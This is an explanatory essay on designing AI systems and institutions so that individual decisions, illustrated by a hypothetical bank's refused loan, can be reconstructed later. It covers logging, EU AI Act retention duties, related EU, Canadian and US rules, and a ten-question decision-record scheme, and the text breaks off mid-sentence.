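# Recoverable AI decisions: how to design systems and institutions so that a decision can be reconstructed afterwards

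## What it means for an AI decision to be recoverable

A decision made with an AI system is recoverable if someone who was not present can later establish what the decision was, what material it rested on, who or what made it, under which rule and for what reasons. Recoverability depends on the evidence that still exists when somebody asks, not on whether the decision was good. An organisation may be able to reconstruct an unlawful refusal in full but lack the evidence to reconstruct a sound one.

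Banks, insurers and public offices kept files on consequential decisions long before AI. If a file lacked detail, a lawyer could still question the clerk. A lawyer can't fall back on questioning an AI system, because the model keeps no memory of the case, its maker may have replaced it within months, and the documents it read may have changed since. The provider, which supplies the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it to make decisions, usually hold the surviving evidence between them, and anything neither kept at the time is usually lost.

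### A constructed example: one refused loan

A hypothetical bank in the EU uses an AI agent, meaning an AI model that acts through tools, for example by querying databases or sending messages. The agent handles 10,000 loan applications a day and makes 12 model calls on each. It refuses one applicant, who challenges the refusal 18 months later. At that rate, the agent has by then handled about 5.5 million applications and made about 66 million model calls, 12 of which concern the disputed refusal.

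A model call is a single request in which software sends text to a model and the model returns text. One call might extract the income from a payslip, and another might compare that income with the bank's lending policy. The model version is the exact form of the model that answered. Providers update their models, sometimes without changing the product name, and two versions can answer the same question differently. Retrieved documents are texts that the system looks up and adds to the model's input, such as a credit report or the lending policy. The answer depends on the wording of those documents that day, and the bank may have rewritten its policy since.

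A hash is a short string of characters that software computes from data. The same file always yields the same hash, and changing one comma yields a different one. If the bank stored a hash of the policy text when the agent read it, and can show that nobody has altered the hash, it can prove 18 months later that a copy of the policy matches the text the agent read. If the text is lost, the bank cannot rebuild it from the hash.

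The applicant will want to know why the bank said no, whether the income and debts it used were correct, and whether a person ever looked at the case. The bank has to answer, and it also needs to know which model version ran, which edition of the lending policy the agent retrieved, and whether the agent followed it. If something went wrong, the bank needs to know how many other applicants the same fault affected. A regulator will ask whether the refusal complied with the rules in force on that day, whether the bank or its provider was responsible, and why it should trust documents that the bank itself produces.

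A log, the time-ordered record of events that a system writes automatically, can mainly show what happened and when. A decision record should show more, because it covers a single decision and includes what was decided, on what material, by whom, under which rule and with what limits. Reasons are the hardest part to recover. A model asked for them 18 months later will write a new explanation, and courts are often wary of reasons that an institution gives only after a challenge.

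### Three goals that resemble it

Reconstructing a decision is different from explaining how a model generally behaves. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output, and a bank can use them to describe its model's general tendencies, such as being more likely to refuse applicants with short credit histories. Those tendencies do not show whether the agent misread a particular applicant's payslip. Even an explanation of that single output would not show whether the agent applied a policy the bank had withdrawn the week before.

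Recoverability concerns a single past decision, whereas scientific reproducibility concerns whether a finding holds when somebody else repeats the work, usually on average over many runs. If the bank runs the application again and the agent now approves it, that is useful evidence about how stable the system is, but the bank still has to explain the original refusal.

The third goal has the same name, because engineers call a system recoverable when it can resume work after a failure. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) uses the word for an agent's ability to choose a justified place to restart and a permitted next step, or to stop. In the paper's example, an agent is editing a document when a tool call fails. Checkpoint A holds an approved version, and the later checkpoint B holds an edit that failed a required check. Restoring the newest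 state would bring back B, but a system that is recoverable in this sense returns to A, provided the approval still applies and a retry is allowed.

The two meanings are connected in one way. Zhang and Liu show that an agent can restart from the forbidden version B, repair it, and deliver a good document that shows no sign of the wrong choice. They therefore require the system to keep the evidence it used to choose. From here on, recoverability refers only to reconstructing a past decision, not to undoing it or restarting a failed system.

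### From the flight recorder to a design requirement

The usual model is the aircraft flight recorder, which stores instrument data throughout every flight in a casing built to survive a crash, so that investigators can read it afterwards. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed the same for robots and autonomous systems, with a device that continuously records sensor readings and relevant internal states. They argued that this record would be critical to finding out why and how a robot caused an accident, and so to establishing who was responsible. Futurism's *Experts Want Robots to Have an "Ethical Black Box"* reports Winfield's view that if an investigator arrived after a serious accident and found no data log, working out what happened would be more or less impossible.

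The analogy is useful because it shows that somebody has to install the recorder before anyone knows there will be an accident. It fits a loan refusal less well in other respects. People notice a crash immediately, so a recorder can keep only the most recent hours of flight without losing anything that matters. A loan refusal looks like thousands of others until the complaint arrives, so the bank cannot know which file to save, and the evidence has to last 18 months.

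Sensor readings also contain little information about authority or purpose. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) addresses both. The traceability principle, as Kroll states it, requires establishing how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. It connects mechanical records to the aims of governance. Kroll drew requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the available tools, and found gaps between the two. Traceability in this sense is broader than recoverability, since it covers the whole system and its history. But reconstructing a single refusal also requires part of that history, because nobody can tell which rule applied without knowing what rules the bank had given the agent.

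Technical standards define traceability in more modest-sounding terms. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a software life-cycle standard that defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between entities such as requirements, system elements and tasks. The paper also cites a design principle from NIST, the US standards agency, that a security-relevant action must be traceable to the party on whose behalf the system takes it. It accepts these definitions but cautions that no instrument in the traced record decides whether an action was justified. The bank could link the refusal to an application, a policy and a responsible manager, but a human reader would still have to judge whether the refusal was justified.

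By 2026 several authors were asking that systems be designed so that their decisions could be reconstructed. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the example of a company's agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. According to the paper, in most deployed agent systems nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who or what was responsible. The paper treats a defensible audit as a verdict with five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from alteration. It uses the term "action recoverability" for the property that corresponds to the first part.

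Nian and colleagues base their argument for early design on a formal result. When a machine checks a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" against the record, there are three possible results: complied, violated or undecidable. If no relevant entry contains a field that the rule needs, the result is undecidable, however many events the system has logged. They concede that this finding is not deep, but it matters in practice because nobody can add the missing field to last year's entries. A bank that logged all 66 million calls but never recorded human approvals could not show from its log that a person approved this refusal.

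Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, reach a similar position on a different kind of decision, whether to deploy an AI system or keep paying for it. They allow a decision D only when the confidence that evidence E gives it, Conf(D | E), exceeds a threshold τ(D), which rises with the stakes. In their illustration, two hospitals run the same diagnostic model at the same 94% accuracy. Hospital A introduced it through a randomised rollout, logs the cases in which clinicians overrule it, and keeps an audit trail. Hospital B has only the accuracy figure. Only Hospital A can defend its decision to keep using the model. Srivastava and Sah observe that by the time someone asks a question, the evidence needed to answer it has often been permanently lost. This applies at least as strongly to a single refused loan, because an average can't make up for missing evidence about one case.

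### The argument from banking, and a number that does not hold up

Some authors go further and claim that banks lose a great deal of money because they cannot reconstruct decisions. Aggarwal (2026), in *The Irrecoverable Institution*, argues that banks running AI agents need replay more than they need explainability. In the narrow sense, replay means running a decision again with the same model, inputs and settings to see whether the result is the same. Aggarwal uses "Decision Replay" more broadly, to mean the ability to trace a decision back, through any number of agents, to the policy and authorisation behind it. Aggarwal argues that explanation methods show how a model arrived at an output but cannot show whether the process was properly authorised. This part of the argument is persuasive, and the withdrawn lending policy above is an example of the problem.

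The paper claims that in each of four failures, 35% to 60% of the losses resulted directly from failing to "track, audit, and act on decisions". The failures are the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, the UK government bond ("gilt") market in September 2022, Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, and a credit decision by an AI agent. The author has a commercial interest in this claim. The paper builds on the Decision Integrity Chain, a framework that Aggarwal has trademarked, and a September 2026 reposting directs readers to Aggarwal's own website. In *The Foundation*, Aggarwal (2026) also invites people in banking who face a decision their institution cannot fully explain to read about working with the author. This interest doesn't refute the figure, but it is a good reason to compare it with the public record.

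Knight is the most favourable case. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Old code on that server turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Staff watched a huge position build up in one account and could not quickly tell where it came from. One attempted fix, removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, made the problem worse. The inability to trace events therefore cost Knight money while they were still unfolding.

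The order does not divide the loss by cause, though, and gives no basis for a figure of 35% or 60%. It focuses largely on missing controls. A simple double-check of the installation could have averted the episode, and Knight had no automatic stop tied to a firm-wide capital limit. The SEC could also reconstruct the morning in detail, including the 97 automated emails that flagged an error before the market opened and that nobody acted on. Much of what happened at Knight was therefore recoverable, but that did not prevent the loss.

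*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer's commentary on the blog Kitchen Soap, warns that the order cannot serve as a post-mortem. A finding that a check "could have" prevented an accident supports a legal charge, but it may explain little about why their actions made sense to the people involved.

Silicon Valley Bank fits the claim less well. The Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's board and managers for failing to manage their risks and its own supervisors for acting too slowly. The law firm Shearman's summary, *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*, lists interest-rate risk, liquidity risk and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory warnings, three times the average of its peers, so the problems were on record but had not been fixed. Kodres (2023), in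 *Liquidity Risk (Mis)Management*, treats the gilt episode as a second case of badly managed liquidity risk. The paper's abstract doesn't name an institution for the agent's credit decision, so outsiders have no public record to compare it with.

Aggarwal's wording may explain part of the mismatch. A failure to "act on" decisions covers almost any ignored warning, which is a different fault from being unable to reconstruct a decision. A bank should not rely on the percentage in its business case. A simpler and better reason for recoverability is that the bank must be able to answer an applicant's complaint.

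### Is prevention more important?

The main objection to making decisions recoverable is that a firm that can stop a harmful action has less need to reconstruct it, and that money spent on records can't be spent on controls. This is largely right when harm is fast, large and easy to recognise, as it was at Knight, which needed an automatic stop far more than better records.

Nian and colleagues reply that one mechanism can do both jobs. They point to Aegis, a program from their group that intercepts each tool call before it runs, checks it against rules, and then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human. In tests, it blocked all 48 prepared attacks and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also wrote a signed record of each call, with each entry containing the hash of the previous one. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. If each of the 12 model calls in the constructed loan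 case led to one check, the application would take about a tenth of a second longer.

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is thin in places, because the group tested its own tools on a small set of attacks and has not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Still, the evidence makes it hard to argue that control and record-keeping must compete for the same money, at least where an agent acts through tools. The paper also argues that better-behaved models would not make audits unnecessary, because if a system records little, nobody can show what a model did, even if its aims were perfect.

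Prevention has a limit of its own, which matters more for lending. A control can block only what somebody has described in advance. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) compares two approaches. Designers can fix a rule beforehand and build the system to obey it, or they can keep records and let an overseer judge the conduct afterwards. Engineers prefer the first approach, and it is the right one for a bridge. It falls short where rules are very complex, contested or in need of interpretation, and Kroll counts fairness and non-discrimination among those areas. An unfair refusal can pass every automatic check the bank has, and may be discovered only when somebody compares it with other cases or when the applicant produces the payslip that the agent misread.

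## Deciding which decisions must be recoverable, and for how long

Before anyone challenges a decision, an organisation has to choose which decisions it will be able to reconstruct. It cannot keep everything for ever, because EU data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. So for each kind of decision, it needs to settle how detailed the record will be and when to delete it.

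### Listing and ranking the decisions

The list should name decisions, not AI systems. A register of systems at the constructed bank would have a single line for the loan agent, but the agent can refuse an application, approve it, ask for another document or pass the case to staff, and an applicant might challenge any of these. Most of its 12 model calls are only steps toward one of these decisions. Extracting the income from a payslip is one such step, but a mistake there can cause a refusal, so the extraction belongs in the record of the refusal.

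The EU AI Act's right to an explanation offers a usable threshold for ranking decisions by stakes. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. These can include a loan refusal, but not the wording of a reminder email. Decisions that call for judgement also need a more detailed record than mechanical ones. The Australian government's guidance *Accountability* suggests that agencies consider what records they will keep of the decision-maker's reasoning wherever a decision requires discretion.

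A lender can easily misjudge how late a challenge might arrive. It may need to keep the record of an approval for longer than the record of a refusal, even though refusals seem more likely to draw complaints. A borrower who defaults in the sixth year of a loan may argue that the bank should never have lent the money, and EU consumer credit law obliges lenders to check that borrowers can repay.

The bank can correct mistakes about retention more easily than mistakes about depth, because it can shorten a retention period at any time and lengthen one for records it still holds.

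### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its heaviest record-keeping duties on high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses. AI in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, can also be high-risk. Credit assessment is an Annex III use, as the National Law Review notes, so the hypothetical bank's agent is high-risk.

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system goes on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. These purposes all concern the system as a whole, so a log could serve them well without showing why the agent refused one applicant.

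The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. The log must then include at least:

- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

An investigator could reconstruct much of a mistaken match from these items. A missed match is harder to reconstruct, because the minimum covers input data only for searches that found somebody.

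Under the EU AI Act, providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets this rule for providers, and Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets it for deployers. A deployer that keeps logs for only six months should be able to explain why that is long enough for a system whose decisions people can contest for years.

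Documents about the system last much longer. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, quality-management documentation and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 18*). Five years on, an investigator might be able to read how the provider designed the agent but find no record of what it did on a particular day.

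### When the duties begin

The duties in these articles were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in Annex I products. It did not change the wording of the logging and retention duties. According to its preamble, the delay was partly due to technical standards that were not ready.

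Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers the type and model, so if one unit was lawfully on the market in time, later identical units are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private banks have no such deadline. A bank could in principle run an agent from 2027 for years without any logging duty under the Act. This may be rare in practice, because providers update agents often, but banks and regulators may well disagree about whether a new model version is a significant change of design.

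### The right to an explanation

A person affected by a decision can ask the deployer for clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86* page lists the conditions for this right, which covers most Annex III uses, including credit. Article 86 sets no deadline for asking, so an applicant who was refused credit could request an explanation 18 months later. A deployer that kept its logs for only the six-month minimum would have deleted them a year earlier.

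The start date of this right is unclear. Article 86 is outside the part of the Act that the amendment postponed, and *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), still gives August 2026 as the general application date. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual on an Austrian ministry's website, gave the same date before the amendment. On paper, the right already exists. But it covers only decisions that rest on high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts older systems from almost the whole Act. An applicant who relied on Article 86 today would probably face both objections.

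This should not reassure deployers much, because other EU laws already give similar rights. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of solely automated decisions. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European federation of consumer groups, describes the leading case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A woman wanted a phone contract, but an algorithm rated her as financially unreliable, and the company refused to explain why, citing its trade secrets among other defences. The EU's Court of Justice held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles behind the result of the "actual" profiling. A general account of the scoring model would not be enough, and a company can explain the actual result only if it still knows which data and rules produced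 it.

The Consumer Credit Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which applies from 20 November 2026, adds a right to human intervention when a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically. The applicant can ask for an explanation and for a review of the decision.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, which BEUC takes to mean that it does not apply whenever the GDPR entitles the person to an explanation. Article 86 would then matter most when an employee approves the agent's recommendation. Such a decision may fall outside the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions, but Article 86 covers any decision the deployer takes based on the system's output. BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without being asked. The Act does not require this, but it would help recoverability because the bank would have to record its reasons while the evidence still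 existed.

### When missing evidence counts against the defendant

The Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, gives companies a stronger incentive to keep evidence. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. If the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to rebut this.

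Routinely deleting logs early may not trigger this presumption, because the manufacturer no longer has the evidence. But the court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the harm in question. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires. Claimants generally have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. They must also sue within ten years of the product's arrival on the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. A maker of medical AI should plan its log retention around those periods rather than around six months.

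The refused loan applicant cannot use these rules, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive with disclosure powers for claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025.

EU equality law may help the applicant instead. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination by sex or ethnic origin, the other side must disprove it. The Court of Justice held in *Meister* (C-415/10, 2012), a case about a rejected job applicant, that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can be one of those facts. A bank that cannot produce the file on a rejected application may therefore struggle to defend itself, even if the decision was fair.

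### Canada and the United States

Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, focuses on the model. Its Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers all models, including AI. OSFI expects banks and insurers to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and document each one throughout its life, with closer scrutiny for riskier models. In *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, Friesen (2026) wrote in July that institutions had under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions.

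The guideline should produce good evidence about a lending model, but it sets no retention period for the file on an individual refusal. AEPROSER, a Spanish association of outsourcing firms, warned the Financial Stability Board in its *Response to Consultation* that a bank with a compliant model may still be unable to reconstruct a disputed decision. It suggested that the Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, add a disputed credit decision to its case studies.

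Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Stating that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The lender must keep the application, the information it used and the notice for 25 months after notifying a consumer.

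An American lender facing the hypothetical challenge at 18 months would still have to keep the file for another seven months. It would also have reasons dating from the refusal, which is the main strength of the American approach. However, the lender has to keep the file for only 25 months, while applicants can sue for up to five years. The retention period suited an older two-year limit on lawsuits, which Congress extended in 2010, but the retention rule stayed the same. Regulation B also does not expressly require the lender to record which model version ran.

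### Six months of logs and an 18-month challenge

Suppose the AI Act applies in full to the constructed bank's agent because the system first went on the market after 2 December 2027. If the bank keeps logs for only six months, it deletes the logs of the disputed refusal a year before the challenge arrives. By the time of the challenge, it has also deleted the logs for about 3.7 million of the 5.5 million applications the agent has handled since the refusal. The bank therefore can't use its logs to answer the applicant or to find most of the other people the same fault affected.

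A bank that did this would probably have misread the Act. Article 26(6) has a special rule for financial institutions, which must keep the logs as part of their documentation under EU financial services law. Article 19 has a matching rule for financial institutions that are providers. Neither rule gives a number of months, and the natural reading is that the logs must be kept as long as the documentation they belong to.

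EU law sets no single retention period for loan files, so the bank has to check its national rules. Germany's Banking Act, for instance, requires banks to keep the records that document their business for at least five years. If the logs count as such records, a German bank would still have them at month 18. No such rule would apply to an employer that used AI to reject a job applicant.

The bank should also compare its retention period with the time limits on claims. Germany's general limit is three years from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it, so nearly four years can pass. France's is five years from when the claimant knew or should have known of the claim. The European Union's amending regulation gives the AI Office, the Commission's own AI supervisor, five years from an infringement to impose a fine. The AI Office mainly supervises systems whose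 provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so its powers are more likely to apply to the bank's supplier than to the bank. It can order a company to retain documents, but the order can't bring back documents the company has already deleted.

The hypothetical bank might adopt the following schedule. The periods are illustrative, and the bank would have to check them against national law.

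| Decision | Stakes | Latest ordinary challenge | Depth of record | Retention period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a loan | High | About five years | Full file, including inputs, policy text, model version, human review and reasons | Six years |
| Approving a loan | High if the borrower later defaults | Several years after the loan ends | Full file | Life of the loan plus six years |
| Passing a case to staff | Moderate, mainly delay | Together with the final decision | What triggered the referral and who took the case | Same as the final decision |
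| Choosing the wording of a reminder | Low | A few months | Automatic log only | The minimum for that log |

A six-year retention period is one year longer than the French limit. It won't cover every late claim, since the German and French limits both depend on what the claimant knew. If a complaint arrives within that period, the bank should suspend deletion of the file until the dispute ends.

The bank also needs to check that the schedule covers the agent's actual logs. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, most mid-sized companies have retention policies. But they often lack proof that the policies cover the AI system in question and that somebody knows how to retrieve the records.

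### Would the required logs settle a dispute?

Zhao (2026) objects in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that Article 12 requires logging but does not specify which records would settle a given claim. The engineering guide *Record-keeping* also finds no specific guidance in the Act on what data to record.

Zhao constructs an example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent emails an attachment to a press address after somebody confirms it in a chat window. The agent's log records the confirmation and the mail gateway's log records the delivery, but the firm's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no permission that covers the email. Whether a person approved the email depends on what the firm means by approval. If its policy requires a permission from that server, and the server's log is complete for the period, the email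 disproves the firm's claim.

Zhao's remedy is to specify four things before anyone reads the logs: the policy and its version, the actions and period that the claim covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The hypothetical bank could make the claim "a person reviews every refusal" checkable by stating that a named credit officer confirmed each refusal in a given month before the letter went out, as the policy in force at the time required. The evidence would be the sign-in log of the officers' software and the dispatch log of the letters, neither of which the agent writes. A single letter sent without an earlier confirmation would disprove the claim.

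Article 12 has a reasonable defence, which is that it must cover uses as different as marking exams, controlling borders and assessing credit, and one list of fields would suit few of them. Legislators did write a minimum list for biometrics, where they had one use in mind. For the rest, the EU relies on technical standards to supply the detail.

Those standards are late. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft of the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2026), between November 2025 and February 2026. In June 2026, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage and that its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage, at which national bodies comment and vote. In September 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 was still a final draft and prEN 18229-1 still awaited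 approval.

The draft standards may not close the gap even when they are finished. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* page says ISO/IEC 24970 covers common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, which suggests it will be fairly general. Zhao examined other draft guidance, including work by NIST and the internet standards body IETF. The drafts set out what a system should record or enable, but not which records would settle a particular claim.

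Zhao's objection is therefore sound, and a bank cannot rely on Article 12 to decide which records to keep. For each class of decision, the bank has to write down the questions it expects, then identify the records needed to answer them.

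## Deciding what the record of one decision must contain

A bank that must list the questions it expects could take them from past complaints, but it would miss anything nobody has complained about yet. Researchers have looked for a firmer basis in how courts review decisions, in archival practice, and in what later readers need to do with a file.

### Reviewing the whole process

When an English court reviews a decision by a public body, it generally asks whether the body considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and made the decision itself, rather than whether the outcome was right. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, so the review depends heavily on what the court can find out about the process. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) extend this approach to automated decisions in the public and private sectors and call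 it reviewability.

They divide the life of a system into four stages with twelve steps, each of which may call for records:

- commissioning: defining the problem, assessing the impact and procuring the system
- model building: collecting data, preparing it, training the model and testing it
- decision-making: deploying the system, using it and following up the consequences
- investigation: auditing the system and disclosing information about it

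A broad record is useful because the cause of a bad decision often lies outside the model. Suppose a manager at the hypothetical bank, when commissioning the agent, specified three identical payslips as proof of income. The agent would refuse many people with irregular earnings, and the file on a single refusal would not show why unless it referred to that requirement. Cobbe and colleagues also want organisations to record how staff use a system, since daily practice often departs from the written procedure.

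Cobbe and colleagues argue against recording everything, because that would take vast amounts of storage, leave reviewers with too much to search, and build up personal data that could harm people if it leaked. They say an organisation should instead work out who may demand an account at each step, then keep information that is relevant to that demand, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to whoever will read it. These tests are sensible but loose enough that two careful compliance teams could apply them to the same refusal and keep quite different files. Cobbe and colleagues leave record formats to future guidance.

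Archivists have worked on a similar problem under the name "paradata". *Positioning paradata* (Cameron, Franks and Hamidzadeh, 2023) traces the word to the sociologist Mick Couper, who saw in the late 1990s that respondents' keystrokes and cursor movements could help researchers judge a computerised survey. *Tracking the Functions of AI as Paradata & Pursuing Archival Accountability* (Davet, Hamidzadeh and colleagues) adapts the idea to AI in archives. It defines paradata as information about the procedures and tools used to create and process information, and about the people who carry out those procedures.

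Huvila (2025), writing about research in the humanities, argues that documentation needs to cover how people use an AI system as well as the system's technical characteristics. At the bank, the record could include whether the officer who confirmed a refusal opened the payslip or read only the agent's summary.

Paradata does not provide a list of what the record must contain either. For *Navigating accountability*, Cameron, Franks and colleagues (2025) read AI laws and guidance from the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Singapore. They found that the texts clearly describe activities that imply record-keeping, but that it can be hard to tell which documents would be enough.

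### Ten questions, and a test for each

In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) proposes a list of what the record of a single decision should contain. Brandes observes that organisations usually keep a decision's inputs and outcome, but less often keep a record of who applied which rule to which material, and with what limits. Without that information, later readers tend to read too much into the result. They may take an "accepted" label in a dataset to be true, or treat a refused borrower as a bad risk in general.

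Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and if it supports four uses. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites must be able to:

- explain why the decision came out as it did
- bound it, meaning tell what others may and may not rely on it for
- re-derive it, or see exactly why that is impossible
- challenge it

Each of the ten questions is on the list because, without its answer, a reader could not put the record to all four uses, even if the record answered the other nine. The examples in the right-hand column below show this for the constructed loan.

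| Question | Uses that fail without an answer | What could go wrong with the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who claimed what? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Nobody can tell how much the applicant asked for |
| 2. Why was the claim not already settled? | Explain, bound | A borderline case looks clear-cut |
| 3. On what material did the decision rest? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The applicant cannot dispute an income figure without knowing its source |
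| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Nobody can argue that the decider lacked authority |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | A withdrawn policy goes unnoticed |
| 6. What status resulted, and where and for how long does it hold? | All four | The applicant does not know whether to apply again |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | Another department treats the applicant as unreliable |
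| 8. What must stay true for the status to hold? | Bound, challenge | Nobody sees that a corrected payslip undermines the refusal |
| 9. Can anyone re-derive the decision, and what can they not repeat? | Re-derive | A reviewer mistakes a judgement for a calculation |
| 10. Where can somebody challenge it, and on what grounds? | Challenge | The applicant has a good objection and nowhere to send it |

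Brandes wrote this list with an existing record format in mind and does not claim it is the only possible one. The second question also limits when the scheme applies. For Brandes, a matter counts as a decision only if something about it was unsettled, and a plain log entry will do for the rest.

A lender should be careful with that exemption. An automatic rule might refuse an applicant without anyone at the bank having doubts, but the applicant may still dispute the figures the rule used. Brandes does read "unsettled" fairly broadly, to include disagreement about which rule to use. It is safer for the bank to make the record for every refusal.

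### The refused loan as a log entry and as a decision record

In the constructed example, a typical log might contain this line for the last of the agent's 12 model calls:

`14:07:31 application=48213 call=12/12 model=loan-agent-2.3 result=REFUSE latency=840ms`

A full decision record of the same refusal could look like the middle column below. The sums, names and policy wording are invented.

| Question | Decision record | Log entry |
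|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | The applicant claimed to qualify for a loan of €18,000 over 60 months. | Application number only |
| 2. Why unsettled | The payslip includes a monthly allowance of €200 that may or may not be permanent. The result depends on it. | No answer |
| 3. Material | Application form, latest payslip, credit report and lending policy, each with its hash. Net monthly income is €2,500 without the allowance, existing debt payments are €700, and the new instalment would be €350. | No answer |
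| 4. Who decided | The loan agent, model version 2.3, refused. Credit officer 0417 confirmed the refusal before the letter went out. | Model version only |
| 5. Rule | Lending policy, edition 7, rule 12. Debt payments may not exceed 40% of net income, and an allowance counts only if the employer confirms that it is permanent. The file held no confirmation, so payments came to 42%. | No answer |
| 6. Status | Refused, for this application only. The applicant may apply again at any time. | "REFUSE" |
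| 7. Not established | That the applicant is unreliable, or would fail to qualify for a smaller loan. | No answer |
| 8. Conditions | The payslip and credit report are accurate, and the employer has not confirmed the allowance. | No answer |
| 9. Re-derivation | Anyone can repeat the calculation from the figures above. The agent might read the documents differently on another run, and nobody can repeat the officer's judgement. | No answer |
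| 10. Challenge | A second credit officer will review the case if the applicant disputes a figure or the use of the rule, or sends new documents. The credit review desk accepts requests for six years. | No answer |

Eighteen months later, someone who has never seen the case could work out from this record that the application would have met the rule if the allowance had counted, because debt payments would have come to 38.9% of income. They could also work out that a loan of about €15,400 on the same terms would have met the rule even without the allowance. If the applicant now produces a letter from the employer, the bank can see at once why it matters and that it was not in the file on the day of the decision.

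The entry under question 5 gives the rule and the figures but leaves out the model's account of its reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the output.

### What a machine can check

A record can have every field filled and still be useless or untrue, so Brandes separates four properties.

Conformance means that the fields are present, filled in and consistent with each other, which software can check without understanding the case. Only a reader can judge adequacy, which means that the answers are specific enough to use. For example, "Contact customer services" would fill the last row of the loan record but would not help the applicant much.

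Fidelity means that what the record contains is true. If the agent had really read edition 6 of the policy, the loan record would be false even though nothing in it looked wrong, so nobody can establish fidelity from the record alone. Fidelity also depends on timing, because a reader cannot tell an accurate record written later from a rationalisation. Similarly, Brandes notes that US courts allow government agencies to elaborate on the reasons they gave at the time, but not to supply new ones.

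Brandes requires adequacy and fidelity for a sufficient record, but deliberately leaves out merits, meaning whether the decision was right, because a truthful and detailed record of a wrong decision lets someone find the error.

To see how much of this software can catch, Brandes used a format from earlier work by the same author. It comes with a schema, a machine-readable template that specifies which fields a record must have and what kind of value each may hold. Brandes wrote three synthetic records, about a dataset label, the release of an image and a change in a clinical-trial registry. From these Brandes made 164 variants with one defect each:

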